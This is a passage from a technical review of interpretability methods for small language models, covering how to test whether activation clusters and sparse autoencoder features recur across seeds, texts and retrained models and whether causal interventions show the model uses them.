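| What changes | What stays the same | Claim under test |
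|---|---|---|
| Clustering seed | Activations and settings | The cluster comes from the activations, not the random start |
| Text | Language model, layer and settings | The cluster is not peculiar to one set of documents |
| SAE seed | Activations and SAE settings | The features come from the activations, not the SAE's starting values |
| Language model | Architecture, training corpus and method | This kind of training tends to produce the group |

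Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. A cluster that returns with every clustering seed may still depend on which documents were used. If a cluster is missing from a retrained model, the original model may still have it, because two training runs can learn different things. A cluster can also return every time without being separate from its surroundings. For example, k-means with K = 2 will always cut a long, smooth cloud across the middle.

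### Measuring agreement

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 12 in one run may be cluster 40 in the next. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids this problem by looking at pairs of activations:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that both clusterings put in the same cluster. E is the value of S expected by chance for clusters of these sizes. M is the number of pairs that a single clustering puts in the same cluster, averaged over the two clusterings.

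Suppose one run divides six points into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and another divides them into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Six points form 15 pairs. The first run puts 6 pairs in the same cluster and the second puts 7, so the mean, M, is 6.5. The number of pairs expected to share a cluster in both runs by chance, E, is 6 × 7/15, or 2.8. The pairs that do so are ab, de, df and ef, so S is 4.

ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

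On the adjusted Rand index, identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score 0 on average. The unadjusted Rand index is the share of pairs that both runs group together or both separate. Here it is 10/15, or 0.67, which is much higher than the adjusted score because it includes agreement by chance.

The ARI is a poor measure of whether small clusters return. A cluster of 2,000 activations contains about two million pairs, while a cluster of 20 weekday names contains 190, so the weekday cluster could vanish without visibly changing the score. One can check for it by finding the cluster in the second run with the highest Jaccard similarity to it. If that cluster contains 18 of the 20 weekday names and 6 other activations, the two clusters share 18 of their 26 distinct activations, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.69.

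### A new start for the clustering

K-means may produce different clusters from the same data when only its random choices change. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, measured this on GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger model, as it solved mathematics problems. They trained a small network to compress the activations up to each token into 128 numbers, clustered these compressed vectors with K = 64 and merged the clusters into 12 groups. They then changed one thing at a time and compared the new groups with the original ones, using ARI and NMI.

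| Change | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| None (refitted with identical settings) | 0.614 | 0.637 |
| Second k-means seed | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| Third k-means seed | 0.612 | 0.632 |
| K = 32 | 0.585 | 0.630 |
| K = 128 | 0.607 | 0.619 |
| 8 groups | 0.544 | 0.639 |
| 16 groups | 0.629 | 0.643 |
| Compression network retrained, first new seed | 0.551 | 0.556 |
| Compression network retrained, second new seed | 0.489 | 0.531 |

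The first row is the baseline for the others. Refitting with the same K rearranged the groups considerably, and doubling K to 128 rearranged them just as much (ARI 0.607), so the experiment gives no sign that K mattered. Retraining the compression network did lower the agreement, by 0.06 to 0.12. The result for eight groups is ambiguous because its ARI fell but its NMI didn't.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu call about 0.6 the ceiling for these comparisons. This is a rough estimate because it rests on a single refit, and another seed reached 0.645. Ten or twenty refits would give a range to compare other changes with. A low ceiling also doesn't make the groups reliable, because a label that fits a group in one run may not fit any group in the next. The ceiling could be quite different for raw activations from a small model, so each study needs its own estimate.

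In exemplar partitioning, the order of the activations plays the part of the seed. Rumbelow proposes a statistic that predicts from a single run which regions will survive a new order:

D = log₁₀(n c²)

Here n is the number of members and c is the member coherence. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.8 has D = log₁₀(640) = 2.81. One with five members and a coherence of 0.6 has D = log₁₀(1.8) = 0.26. The earlier formula for coherence gives n c² = 1 + (n − 1) r, where r is the average cosine similarity between different members. If the members are unrelated, D is therefore about 0 whatever the size of the region, whereas coherence alone varies with size.

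Rumbelow built dictionaries from Gemma-2-2B with five different orders and measured how closely each region's mean matched its partner in the other runs. D had a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with this measure. Regions in the top fifth by D had an average cosine of 0.80 to 0.83 with their partners, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for those in the bottom fifth. The logarithm of the member count alone reached a rank correlation of 0.62 to 0.65, so most of D's predictive power comes from region size. D ranks the regions but does not give the probability that one will return.

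### New text

A fair test with new text requires splitting the documents, rather than the activations, into two halves, because activations from the same document resemble one another. After clustering each half separately, one assigns activations from a third set of documents to both sets of centroids and computes the ARI between the two assignments. The baseline is the ARI between two seeds on the same half. If the baseline is 0.70, an ARI of 0.68 between the halves means the choice of documents made little difference, while an ARI of only 0.40 means many of the clusters depend on the documents.

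Changing the kind of text is a harder test, and a cluster may fail to return for more than one reason. Weekday names are common in news and may be rare in children's stories, so k-means could have too few examples to form a weekday cluster from the stories. Giving both samples the same number of weekday names distinguishes a shortage of examples from a real difference in the activations.

A related experiment shows how much the choice of text can affect results. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses, which use a map fitted on a corpus to turn a middle-layer activation into scores for output tokens. It fitted lenses to different languages and applied them to the same activations. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, a larger model, an English and a Chinese lens gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses refitted in the same language differed on at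 most 10 per cent. Yet for up to 78 per cent of prompts, the same learned feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens, so much of the difference was in which token was used for similar content. Two clusterings could likewise have different words in each cluster but centroids in similar directions.

### Matching features between autoencoders

Two SAEs trained on the same activations list their features in different orders, so a researcher first has to pair them. The usual approach is to calculate the cosine similarity between every feature in the first dictionary and every feature in the second, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. Suppose the first SAE has features a₁ and a₂, the second has b₁ and b₂, and the similarities are:

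| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both a₁ and a₂ are closest to b₁, but only one of them can be matched to it. Pairing a₁ with b₁ leaves a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.00. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives 1.65, so the algorithm selects that pairing. A simpler method matches every feature to its nearest neighbour, even if several features share the same one. In practice the two methods give nearly the same results.

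Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. For two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on MLP outputs from Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of the features were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30 per cent were shared between two seeds. The dictionary size differs as well as the model, so the lower figure can't be attributed to the model alone.

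Features without a counterpart can still be easy to interpret, so a good explanation is weak evidence that another seed would produce the same feature. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 in a detection test. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10.

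### Which features return

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small after layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a matching feature, meaning one whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, about 75 per cent did. Many features had a match in nearly every other SAE, a smaller group had a match in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

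A feature counted as stable if it returned in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it returned in at most 5 per cent. The shares of stable and unstable features depended on the type of SAE. JumpReLU, one of the types in the table, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
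| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Elsewhere, Gerasimov and colleagues give 44.7 per cent of features as stable and 8.0 per cent as unstable for what appears to be the same setting as the last row, so the exact shares are uncertain. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK ones. But the L1 SAE reconstructs the activations less well, so stability alone does not make it the better choice. Longer training helps only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

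Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because the definitions differ. Suppose a feature has an 80 per cent chance of returning in any new SAE. In a comparison of two SAEs, it would count as shared 80 per cent of the time. If it had to return in both of two further SAEs, it would count as stable 64 per cent of the time. If it had to return in 95 per cent of 95 SAEs, it would almost never count as stable. The percentages also depend on the cosine threshold for a match, and a threshold of 0.7 accepts directions up to about 46 degrees apart.

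In GPT-2, the unstable features mostly concerned the surface of the text. A typical unstable feature was explained as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and a typical stable one as the phrase "no longer". Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues disabled four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Disabling the stable ones still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

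The unstable features together occupied similar parts of the space in every SAE, so they weren't simply noise. For example, if many properties lie in one plane, an SAE can describe points there with one set of directions or with a rotated set. SAEs trained with different seeds may therefore learn different directions in the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 80 ordinary directions and 20 confined to a plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but features for the other 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of returning.

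In GPT-2, the unstable features share a region far larger than a plane. They occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions by an entropy-based count, compared with roughly 620 for equally large sets of stable features. The region is so broad that we learn little about a feature's meaning from knowing that the feature lies in it. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that the rotation explanation may not apply to every unstable feature.

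Comparing the subspaces that two clusters span is more useful for small groups, such as the weekday ring. Two SAEs may place different features around the same ring, so one-to-one matching can fail even though both have found it. The two clusters would still span nearly the same plane. A cluster can also return without all its members. If ten features each had an independent 75 per cent chance of returning, all ten would return only about 6 per cent of the time, but at least five would return about 98 per cent of the time.

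Stability across SAE seeds also distinguishes trained from untrained models, which explanation scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but many of the remaining features still had high explanation scores. The loss of stable features is somewhat surprising, because occurrences of the same word resemble one another even in an untrained model. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the SAE has only 16,384 features, so SAEs trained with different seeds may cover different words.

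### Predicting stability from one autoencoder

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know from a single one which features will return. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs.

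| Active features per token | Features in regular use | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

The drop in stability at 256 active features is partly due to unused features, but even among the features in use, only about 16 per cent were stable. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, and 256 is half that number. An SAE with that many active features may be able to rebuild an activation in many equally good ways. In GPT-2 small, with 64 active features, 57.2 per cent were stable.

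Lim and colleagues then tried to predict which features would be stable. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 in Pythia-70M, compared with 0.61 for how often the feature was active. Six measures together reached 0.87. Crowded features were more stable, but the team had expected the opposite. They had thought that an isolated direction would have to appear with every seed, while directions in a crowded region could rotate between seeds.

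Lim and colleagues also compared when the matched features were active, because in a crowded region a feature can easily pass the 0.7 threshold with a different feature nearby. The typical correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. This is good evidence that the matches are real, and it suggests that the 0.7 threshold is less lenient than the angle makes it seem.

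The samples still included first tokens, whose activations are about 9 times the median length in Pythia-70M and 34 times in GPT-2. Lim and colleagues did not test whether leaving them out would change the result. In all three of these SAE studies, every SAE trained on the same data in the same order, and only the starting values differed. Agreement could well be lower if the text or its order changed too.

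### A newly trained language model

Cosine similarity doesn't work between separately trained language models, because each has its own arbitrary set of axes. A direction that represents weekdays in one model may represent nothing in particular in another. The comparison has to check instead whether the same input tokens cluster together in both models.

The closest evidence for small models concerns single neurons. In 2024, Gurnee and others compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their training seed and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across five seeds. The models could still share a larger proportion of their concepts, because two models can spread the same information over their neurons in different ways. Their activations can form the same groups even if no single neuron in one model has a counterpart in the other.

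Rumbelow compared regions rather than neurons, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each Gemma region, Rumbelow took the prompt that produced its exemplar and found the region where that prompt fell in Llama, then looked up the Llama region's exemplar prompt in Gemma. The two regions correspond if this second prompt falls in the original Gemma region. In the base models, before instruction tuning, 34.5 per cent of Gemma's regions met this criterion, averaged over all pairs of layers.

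That percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. For one pair of layers in the instruction-tuned models, 25 of 37 regions made up entirely of harmful prompts returned, compared with an average of 2.9 when Rumbelow paired the prompts at random. The number of regions also limits the result, because each Llama region leads back to only one Gemma region. If Gemma had 200 regions and Llama 100, at most half of Gemma's could return. The two models also differ in size, architecture and training data, and about half the prompts were requests for harmful content. Two runs of the same small model might agree more closely.

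The PolyPythias runs, with ten models of each size, are well suited to testing whether a cluster returns. For a weekday cluster found in one model, a researcher could run the same text through all ten, cluster each model's activations separately and find the closest match in each of the other nine. A Jaccard similarity above 0.5 in eight of the nine would be a far stronger result than a high score in one.

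This test also needs an untrained baseline, because two untrained models with different seeds could agree well above chance just by clustering occurrences of the same word. The test should measure how much more the trained models agree than the untrained ones, preferably on sentences that use the same word in different senses.

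## Testing whether the model uses the clusters

A weekday cluster that appears in every run may still have no effect on what the model predicts. Later layers and the output matrix respond only to some directions in the residual stream, so an activation can contain information that they don't use.

Suppose the final vectors are close to (1, 0) after singular subjects and (−1, 0) after plural ones. A clustering algorithm would separate the two groups perfectly. Now suppose the output matrix's rows for "is" and "are" differ by (0, 1). The difference between the two words' scores is the dot product of this vector with the final vector, which is close to 0 in both cases. The model would give "is" and "are" almost the same score, even though you could tell from its activations which was right.

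A classifier can find information in a model's activations that the model's output does not express. He et al. found that, during the training of Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, a classifier could tell from the activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output showed it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only trials where a model had given the wrong answer. A classifier trained on the final-layer activations still found the right answer 73.9 per cent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

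The clearest case comes from two-layer models trained to close nested brackets in the right order (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*). Classifiers could estimate how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions the classifiers relied on hardly changed the models' accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by 1.4. However, further tests showed that the removed directions help determine where attention goes, so a removal that hardly changes accuracy doesn't prove that the model never uses a direction.

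### Three interventions

The usual way to test whether a model uses a cluster is to change an activation during a forward pass and run the remaining layers on the result. Let μ be the mean activation, c the cluster's centroid, and d the unit vector pointing from μ to c.

| Intervention | New activation | Expected result if the model uses the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | x − ((x − μ) · d) d | Predictions that depend on the shared property get worse |
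| Replacement | μ + ‖x − μ‖ d | The model continues as it would after a member of the cluster |
| Addition | x + αd | Those continuations become steadily more probable as α rises |

For example, let μ be (0, 0), x be (3, 4) and d be (1, 0). Removal gives (0, 4), replacement gives (5, 0), and addition with α = 2 gives (5, 4). Removal and addition don't change the second coordinate, but replacement sets it to zero, as it would any other component of the activation perpendicular to d.

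Each test can mislead. Removing a direction may have no effect if the model holds the same information at another position or along another direction. Adding a direction can show that later layers respond to it, but not that they depend on it in ordinary text. A large α can also push the activation so far from its normal range that the model produces nonsense.

It helps to predict whether accuracy will rise or fall, as well as by how much, because a test that looks only for some change in the output can count a result that contradicts the hypothesis as a success. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a model of 160 million parameters at a point in training when it chose the right name only 31.7 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The activations contained a direction that separated repeated names from new ones. If this direction caused the errors, subtracting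 it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell to 29.0 per cent when the researchers subtracted the direction once and to 23.0 per cent when they subtracted four times as much.

### Removing a direction

In one experiment, Garg and colleagues found a very large removal effect using CLVQ-VAE, the codebook method. For each text, they found the word that contributed most to the model's prediction, looked up its codebook vector, and removed that vector's direction from a single vector representing the whole text. They then gave the result to a probe, a small classifier they had trained to predict the text's label from unmodified vectors.

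On film reviews in RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.878 to 0.059, a drop of 93.2 per cent. The table compares this drop with two controls.

| Model and texts | No removal | Word's own codebook direction | Other codebook directions in use | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.878 | 0.059 | 0.620 | 0.819 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.825 | 0.531 | 0.776 | 0.824 |
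| Qwen2.5-3B, film reviews | 0.873 | 0.611 | 0.706 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, news | 0.888 | 0.754 | 0.714 | 0.888 |

The word's own direction mattered more than other codebook directions in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the exception being news in Qwen. The drop was also much smaller in GPT-style models. On film reviews it was 30.0 per cent for Qwen and 13.3 per cent for Llama-2-7B, and on news it was 1.6 per cent for Llama.

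An accuracy of 0.059 shows that the probe still has information about sentiment. The reviews have two possible labels, so a probe that had lost all that information would be right about half the time. This probe is wrong 94 per cent of the time, so reversing its answers would make it right 94 per cent of the time.

This can happen because positive and negative reviews lose different directions. Suppose the probe calls a review positive if its first coordinate is larger than its second. A positive review at (3, 2) loses the direction (1, 0) and becomes (0, 2). A negative review at (2, 3) loses (0, 1) and becomes (2, 0). The probe now gets both wrong, although the reviews are as easy to tell apart as before. The experiment shows that the removed directions matter to the probe's decision, but not that removing them erased the concept of sentiment.

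A more basic limitation is that Garg and colleagues trained the probe themselves, so it may rely on directions that the language model ignores. For Qwen and Llama, they represented each text by the average of all its token activations, and these models don't use that average to predict the next token.

The earlier LACOAT experiment avoided this problem by using the model's own predictions. Yu and colleagues subtracted a cluster's centroid from RoBERTa's final-layer vector for the whole text, then had RoBERTa classify the result. This changed 44.0 per cent of its sentiment predictions, while subtracting random vectors of the same length changed 0.14 per cent. On a task that required comparing two sentences, subtracting the centroid changed 8.8 per cent of predictions and subtracting random vectors changed 0.55 per cent.

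This is better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, but RoBERTa had received extra training on each task, and the intervention came after its last layer. The experiment also didn't compare this with subtracting other clusters' centroids. All centroids may share an offset, so subtracting any of them could do more damage than subtracting a random vector.

### Replacing an activation with a centroid

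The researcher who built a cluster tree for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 2026 also tried replacing an activation. The prompt was Java code ending in "import java", which the model normally continued with ".io.InputStream", from the "java" family of packages. The chosen cluster consisted mostly of the token "org" in similar import statements. The researcher replaced the layer-20 activation at the last token with a vector in the direction of this cluster's centroid, keeping the original distance from the mean. The model then continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier", from the "org" family.

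In the other example, the prompt ended mid-sentence at "was", and the replacement came from a cluster of full stops at the ends of sentences. The model continued with a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

Both results match the prediction, but they are only two examples, with no success rate across clusters and no control replacements. Both clusters also consist mainly of a single token, so the intervention may have given later layers only the information that the last token was "org" or a full stop.

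Replacement at the last token is also an easy test to pass, because the model predicts the next token from that token's activation. Inserting a real activation from an "org" import would almost certainly make the model continue as if it had read "org". The result shows that the centroid, an average of many activations, retains enough information to have this effect, but not that the model treats the cluster's members as a category.

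### Choosing controls

Removing a random direction is a fair control only if it changes the activation by as much as the real intervention does. Centred activations are nearly at right angles to most random directions, so removing one barely changes the activation, whereas removing a cluster's direction from one of its members may change it a lot. It's better to measure how far the real intervention moves the activation, then move the activation the same distance in random directions.

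Centroids of other clusters are a stricter control than random directions because they lie where activations occur. In the RoBERTa experiment, removing a random direction lowered accuracy on film reviews by 6 points, while removing other codebook directions lowered it by 26 points. Comparing only with random directions would have made the effect look more specific than it was.

Another check is to apply the same change to tokens outside the cluster, in unrelated text, and record how much the training loss rises. If the intervention on weekdays also makes the model much worse at predicting words in recipes, it has probably caused general damage.

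A centroid may also be a vector that the model never produces. If the seven days of the week lie evenly around a ring, their centroid is in the middle, where there is no day. Restoring the original distance from the mean, as in the Qwen experiment, corrects the length but not the direction. A sensible precaution is to repeat the test with the real activation nearest the centroid and with a few random members of the cluster. If these activations work and the centroid doesn't, the cluster may still matter, but the centroid represents it poorly.

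Even if editing a direction has a specific effect, the direction may not be one of the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with soft-frozen decoders, in which each direction had to stay close to its random starting value. These SAEs did as well as fully trained ones at causal editing.

### Grouping inputs by mechanism

One can also group inputs by which parts of the model contribute to the answer, instead of clustering activations and then checking whether the model uses the clusters. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) does this with GPT-2 small and two larger models. It treats a model as a network of attention heads and MLPs, where each part connects to the later parts that can use its output. GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of these connections.

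Their method has four steps:

1. For each prompt, it estimates how much every connection contributes to the difference in score between the right answer and a wrong one.
2. It keeps the strongest connections, enough to account for 99 per cent of the total contribution, and records only whether each connection is on this list.
3. It uses PCA to reduce the list to 20 numbers.
4. It groups the prompts with k-means.

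GPT-2 small received prompts from two tasks: completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary", and continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. K-means produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task.

Rai and colleagues also found that some variants of the name task formed separate clusters. Prompts with people's names and prompts with single letters instead of names always fell into separate clusters. All 99 prompts with three people formed another cluster, but passive sentences were spread over three. For these comparisons, the researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants because their automatic rule produced too many clusters.

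They then tested the groups with interventions. For each cluster, they kept the most important 5 per cent of connections, called a circuit, and replaced the signals in all others with signals from a prompt that had a different answer. They scored the circuit by

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in score between the right and wrong answers, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with all its connections replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than ∅.

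In GPT-2, circuits from clusters of one task scored highly on that task and near zero on almost all prompts from the other. Random groups of the same sizes gave circuits that worked on both tasks, so the separation didn't come simply from dividing the data. The circuits for names and letters differed less sharply. On letter prompts, the names circuit scored 0.56 and the letters circuit 0.83. On name prompts, the names circuit scored 0.73 and the letters circuit 0.60.

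The evidence is weaker for most other variants. Names and letters were the only pair, of the ten tested in GPT-2, in which neither circuit worked well enough on the other's prompts. Across all three models, when at least one circuit in a pair worked on both variants, the method was not consistently better than random grouping at revealing a difference.

This approach ties the clusters more closely to the model's computation, but the contribution scores are estimates, and Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses. Prompts from the two tasks also look very different, so clustering their activations might have separated them too. The study didn't test this, because it compared its groups only with random ones. The method groups prompts that use similar connections, but such a group need not correspond to a concept such as "weekday".

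### A test plan for weekdays in GPT-2 small

Suppose k-means on layer 6 of GPT-2 small has produced one cluster of weekdays and another of months. The test needs a prediction for which the difference matters. After "The committee met on Friday", the model should favour words such as "morning", while after "The committee met on October" it should favour numbers. The measured quantity is

D = ln P(morning, afternoon, evening or night) − ln P(a number from 1 to 31)

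where P is the total probability of those next tokens.

The researcher writes 200 pairs of sentences that are identical except that one ends in "Friday" and the other in "October". If D isn't clearly higher after "Friday", GPT-2 doesn't make the distinction in these sentences, and the researcher needs to choose another prediction for the test.

Next, the researcher computes the two centroids from other text, leaving out every occurrence of "Friday" and "October". The centroids must be averages of the original activations, because the running model doesn't use the centred and scaled copies. The intervention adds the difference between the centroids, c_weekday − c_month, to the layer-6 activation at "October". Its effect is

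R = (D_changed − D_October) / (D_Friday − D_October)

R is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model responds as it does to "Friday". *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) used a similar measure in GPT-2 small, recording how much of the original score difference returned after swapping activations between two versions of a film review.

The controls are 100 random shifts and 100 shifts between centroids of other clusters, all of the same length as the real one. To see how large R can get, the researcher also replaces the activation at "October" with a real one for "Friday" from a different pair. Taking it from the same pair would give exactly 1, because the two sentences are identical up to that point. In this invented example, D is 2.0 after "Friday":

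| Change to the activation at "October" | D | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 0 |
| Shift from months to weekdays | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Highest of 100 shifts between other clusters | −2.2 | 0.16 |
| Highest of 100 random shifts | −2.8 | 0.04 |
| Real "Friday" activation from another pair | 1.8 | 0.96 |

A result of 0.70 would support the claim that later layers use the difference between the two clusters. The effect would also extend beyond the words used to compute the centroids, since neither test word was among them. The reverse shift should lower D at "Friday". At "October", the probability of "morning" and similar words should rise too, because D would increase even if the intervention only made numbers less likely. In unrelated text, the shift should raise the loss no more than the control shifts do.

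An R of 0.10 would be evidence against GPT-2 using the clusters, because shifts between unrelated clusters can score higher. If the shift worked for "Monday" and "March", which contributed to the centroids, but not for "Friday" and "October", which didn't, that would suggest GPT-2 responds to particular words rather than a general category. If the real "Friday" activation worked but the shift failed, the activation would contain the information GPT-2 uses, but not along the line between the two centroids. A failure at layer 6 would not rule out use in other layers or for other predictions, so the researcher should choose which layers and predictions to test before seeing any results.

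## What has been found in small models

Researchers have found coherent clusters in small models, in activations and feature directions and also in attention heads' responses and output vectors. Most concern the form of a word or its place in a sentence. Clusters that a person would readily call concepts, such as one for months and seasons, are less common. Researchers have usually put these through only one or two of the tests for whether a cluster could be due to chance, whether it is stable and whether the model uses it.

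### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

In the most detailed survey, *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. They grouped predictions instead of activations. Each item was a context x and the token y that actually came next, described by one susceptibility for each attention head. A susceptibility measures how the head would respond if that pair became slightly more common in the training data.

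Suppose a small share ε of the data is replaced by copies of the pair. If L(w) is the average loss with weights w, and ℓ(w) is the loss on this pair alone, the new average loss is

L(w) + ε(ℓ(w) − L(w))

Now imagine a cloud of possible weights around the trained ones, in which weights with a low loss are more common. The change in the data shifts this cloud a little. Let φ be the rise in the original average loss when only one head's weights move away from their trained values. The rate at which the average of φ changes with ε is, apart from a constant factor,

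χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

This is the head's susceptibility to the pair. For example, take three equally likely settings of a head's weights that raise the average loss by 0, 1 and 2 units. If ℓ − L rises by 0, 3 and 6 units, the covariance is 2 and χ is −2. Damaging the head raises the loss on this prediction by more than the average loss, so the head supports the prediction. If ℓ − L instead falls by 0, 3 and 6 units, χ is +2 and the head works against the prediction.

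Gordon and colleagues estimated these values from 400 sampled settings of the weights, for 780,000 pairs from 13 parts of the Pile. They standardised the values for each head, then subtracted each pair's average over all heads. The subtraction removed differences in how strongly the whole model supports a prediction, which would otherwise have dominated the distances.

They linked each pair to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance, the share of a group's link weight that leads outside it. A small random group has conductance near 1 because nearly all its members' neighbours lie outside it. The algorithm starts at a random pair, ranks other pairs by how often a random walk from there visits them, and cuts the ranking where conductance is lowest. It rejects groups of fewer than 20 pairs and groups that include nearly everything the walk reached. It then removes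 the group it has found and starts again. Nobody has to choose the number of clusters, but the result still depends on these settings and possibly on the starting points.

Many of the clusters separate different uses of the same token:

| Token | Uses that fall in separate clusters |
|---|---|
| Opening bracket | Function call, as in f(x); answer option, as in (a) |
| Full stop | Decimal point; end of a statement |
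| Slash | Division; date; file path or web address |
| Asterisk | Multiplication; formatting mark for emphasis |
| "00" | Minutes in a time; part of a hexadecimal number |

Other clusters contain different tokens. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains letters such as "h", "u" and "y" used as variables after a multiplication sign. These clusters depend on more than the identity of the next token. But seven of the twelve kinds of group that Gordon and colleagues highlight on their map consist of a single token in a particular setting.

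Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, they judged that most had a single theme covering more than 90 per cent of the members. This is better evidence than hand-picked examples, though the judging was not blind.

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from SAEs for the residual stream of Pythia-70M, layers 2 to 4. They counted a feature as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on the cluster's next tokens but not on those of randomly chosen other clusters. By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8 per cent) had a match, so the two methods often pick up similar regularities, even across models of different sizes. But the rule may be lenient. A feature that responds to every opening bracket could match the cluster for brackets in function calls if the random comparison happened to include few other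 brackets. Gordon and colleagues didn't expect a one-to-one correspondence, because several SAE features can be active on one token, while the clusters don't overlap.

The 510 clusters describe kinds of prediction that involve the attention heads in similar ways. They do not show that the residual stream itself has 510 clusters. If the same context occurs twice with different next tokens, the two susceptibility vectors differ, but the activation is the same because the model computes it from the context alone.

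### How the groups form during training

The same research group had already followed a smaller model through training in *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025). That model had 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. At each of four points in training, they computed the 16 susceptibilities for a large sample of tokens and drew a UMAP plot of the results. They coloured the tokens by eight categories chosen beforehand, including word beginnings, word endings, numbers and spaces.

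| Training step | What the plot shows |
|---|---|
| 900 | Little separation between the categories |
| 9,000 | Some spaces form a separate group, while most other categories remain mixed |
| 17,500 | Repeated sequences and word endings lie on opposite sides |
| 49,900 | Most categories occupy their own bands |

Much of the change between steps 9,000 and 17,500 comes from the model learning to continue repeated sequences. After "the cat" has occurred once, some attention heads help predict "cat" when "the" appears again. This skill shows up along the second principal component, whose share of the variance among repeated sequences rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. That rise is further evidence of the separation seen in the plot.

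The categories account for only a small part of the total variation. The first principal component, which separates tokens that the heads support from tokens that they suppress, explained 98.8 per cent of the variance at step 900 and 95.2 per cent at the end. Clustering the raw vectors by distance would therefore mainly group predictions by how well the heads support them.

The group of spaces was unexpected. It contains spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented code, and the number of preceding spaces increases towards the group's outer edge. At step 9,000 the group stayed separate even when Wang and colleagues raised UMAP's neighbour setting from 45 to 125, but it later joined the ordinary spaces. It looks more like a continuous count than a category, similar to the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wang and colleagues have not worked out how the model counts the spaces, and they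 expect the group's prominence to depend on the tokenizer, which often makes single spaces separate tokens.

Wang and colleagues trained the model four times, with different starting weights and data orders. The plots had a similar overall layout each time, though the runs used different attention heads for the same job. This suggests that broad categories are stable across runs. It is weaker evidence about small clusters, which could easily be missed when comparing plots by eye.

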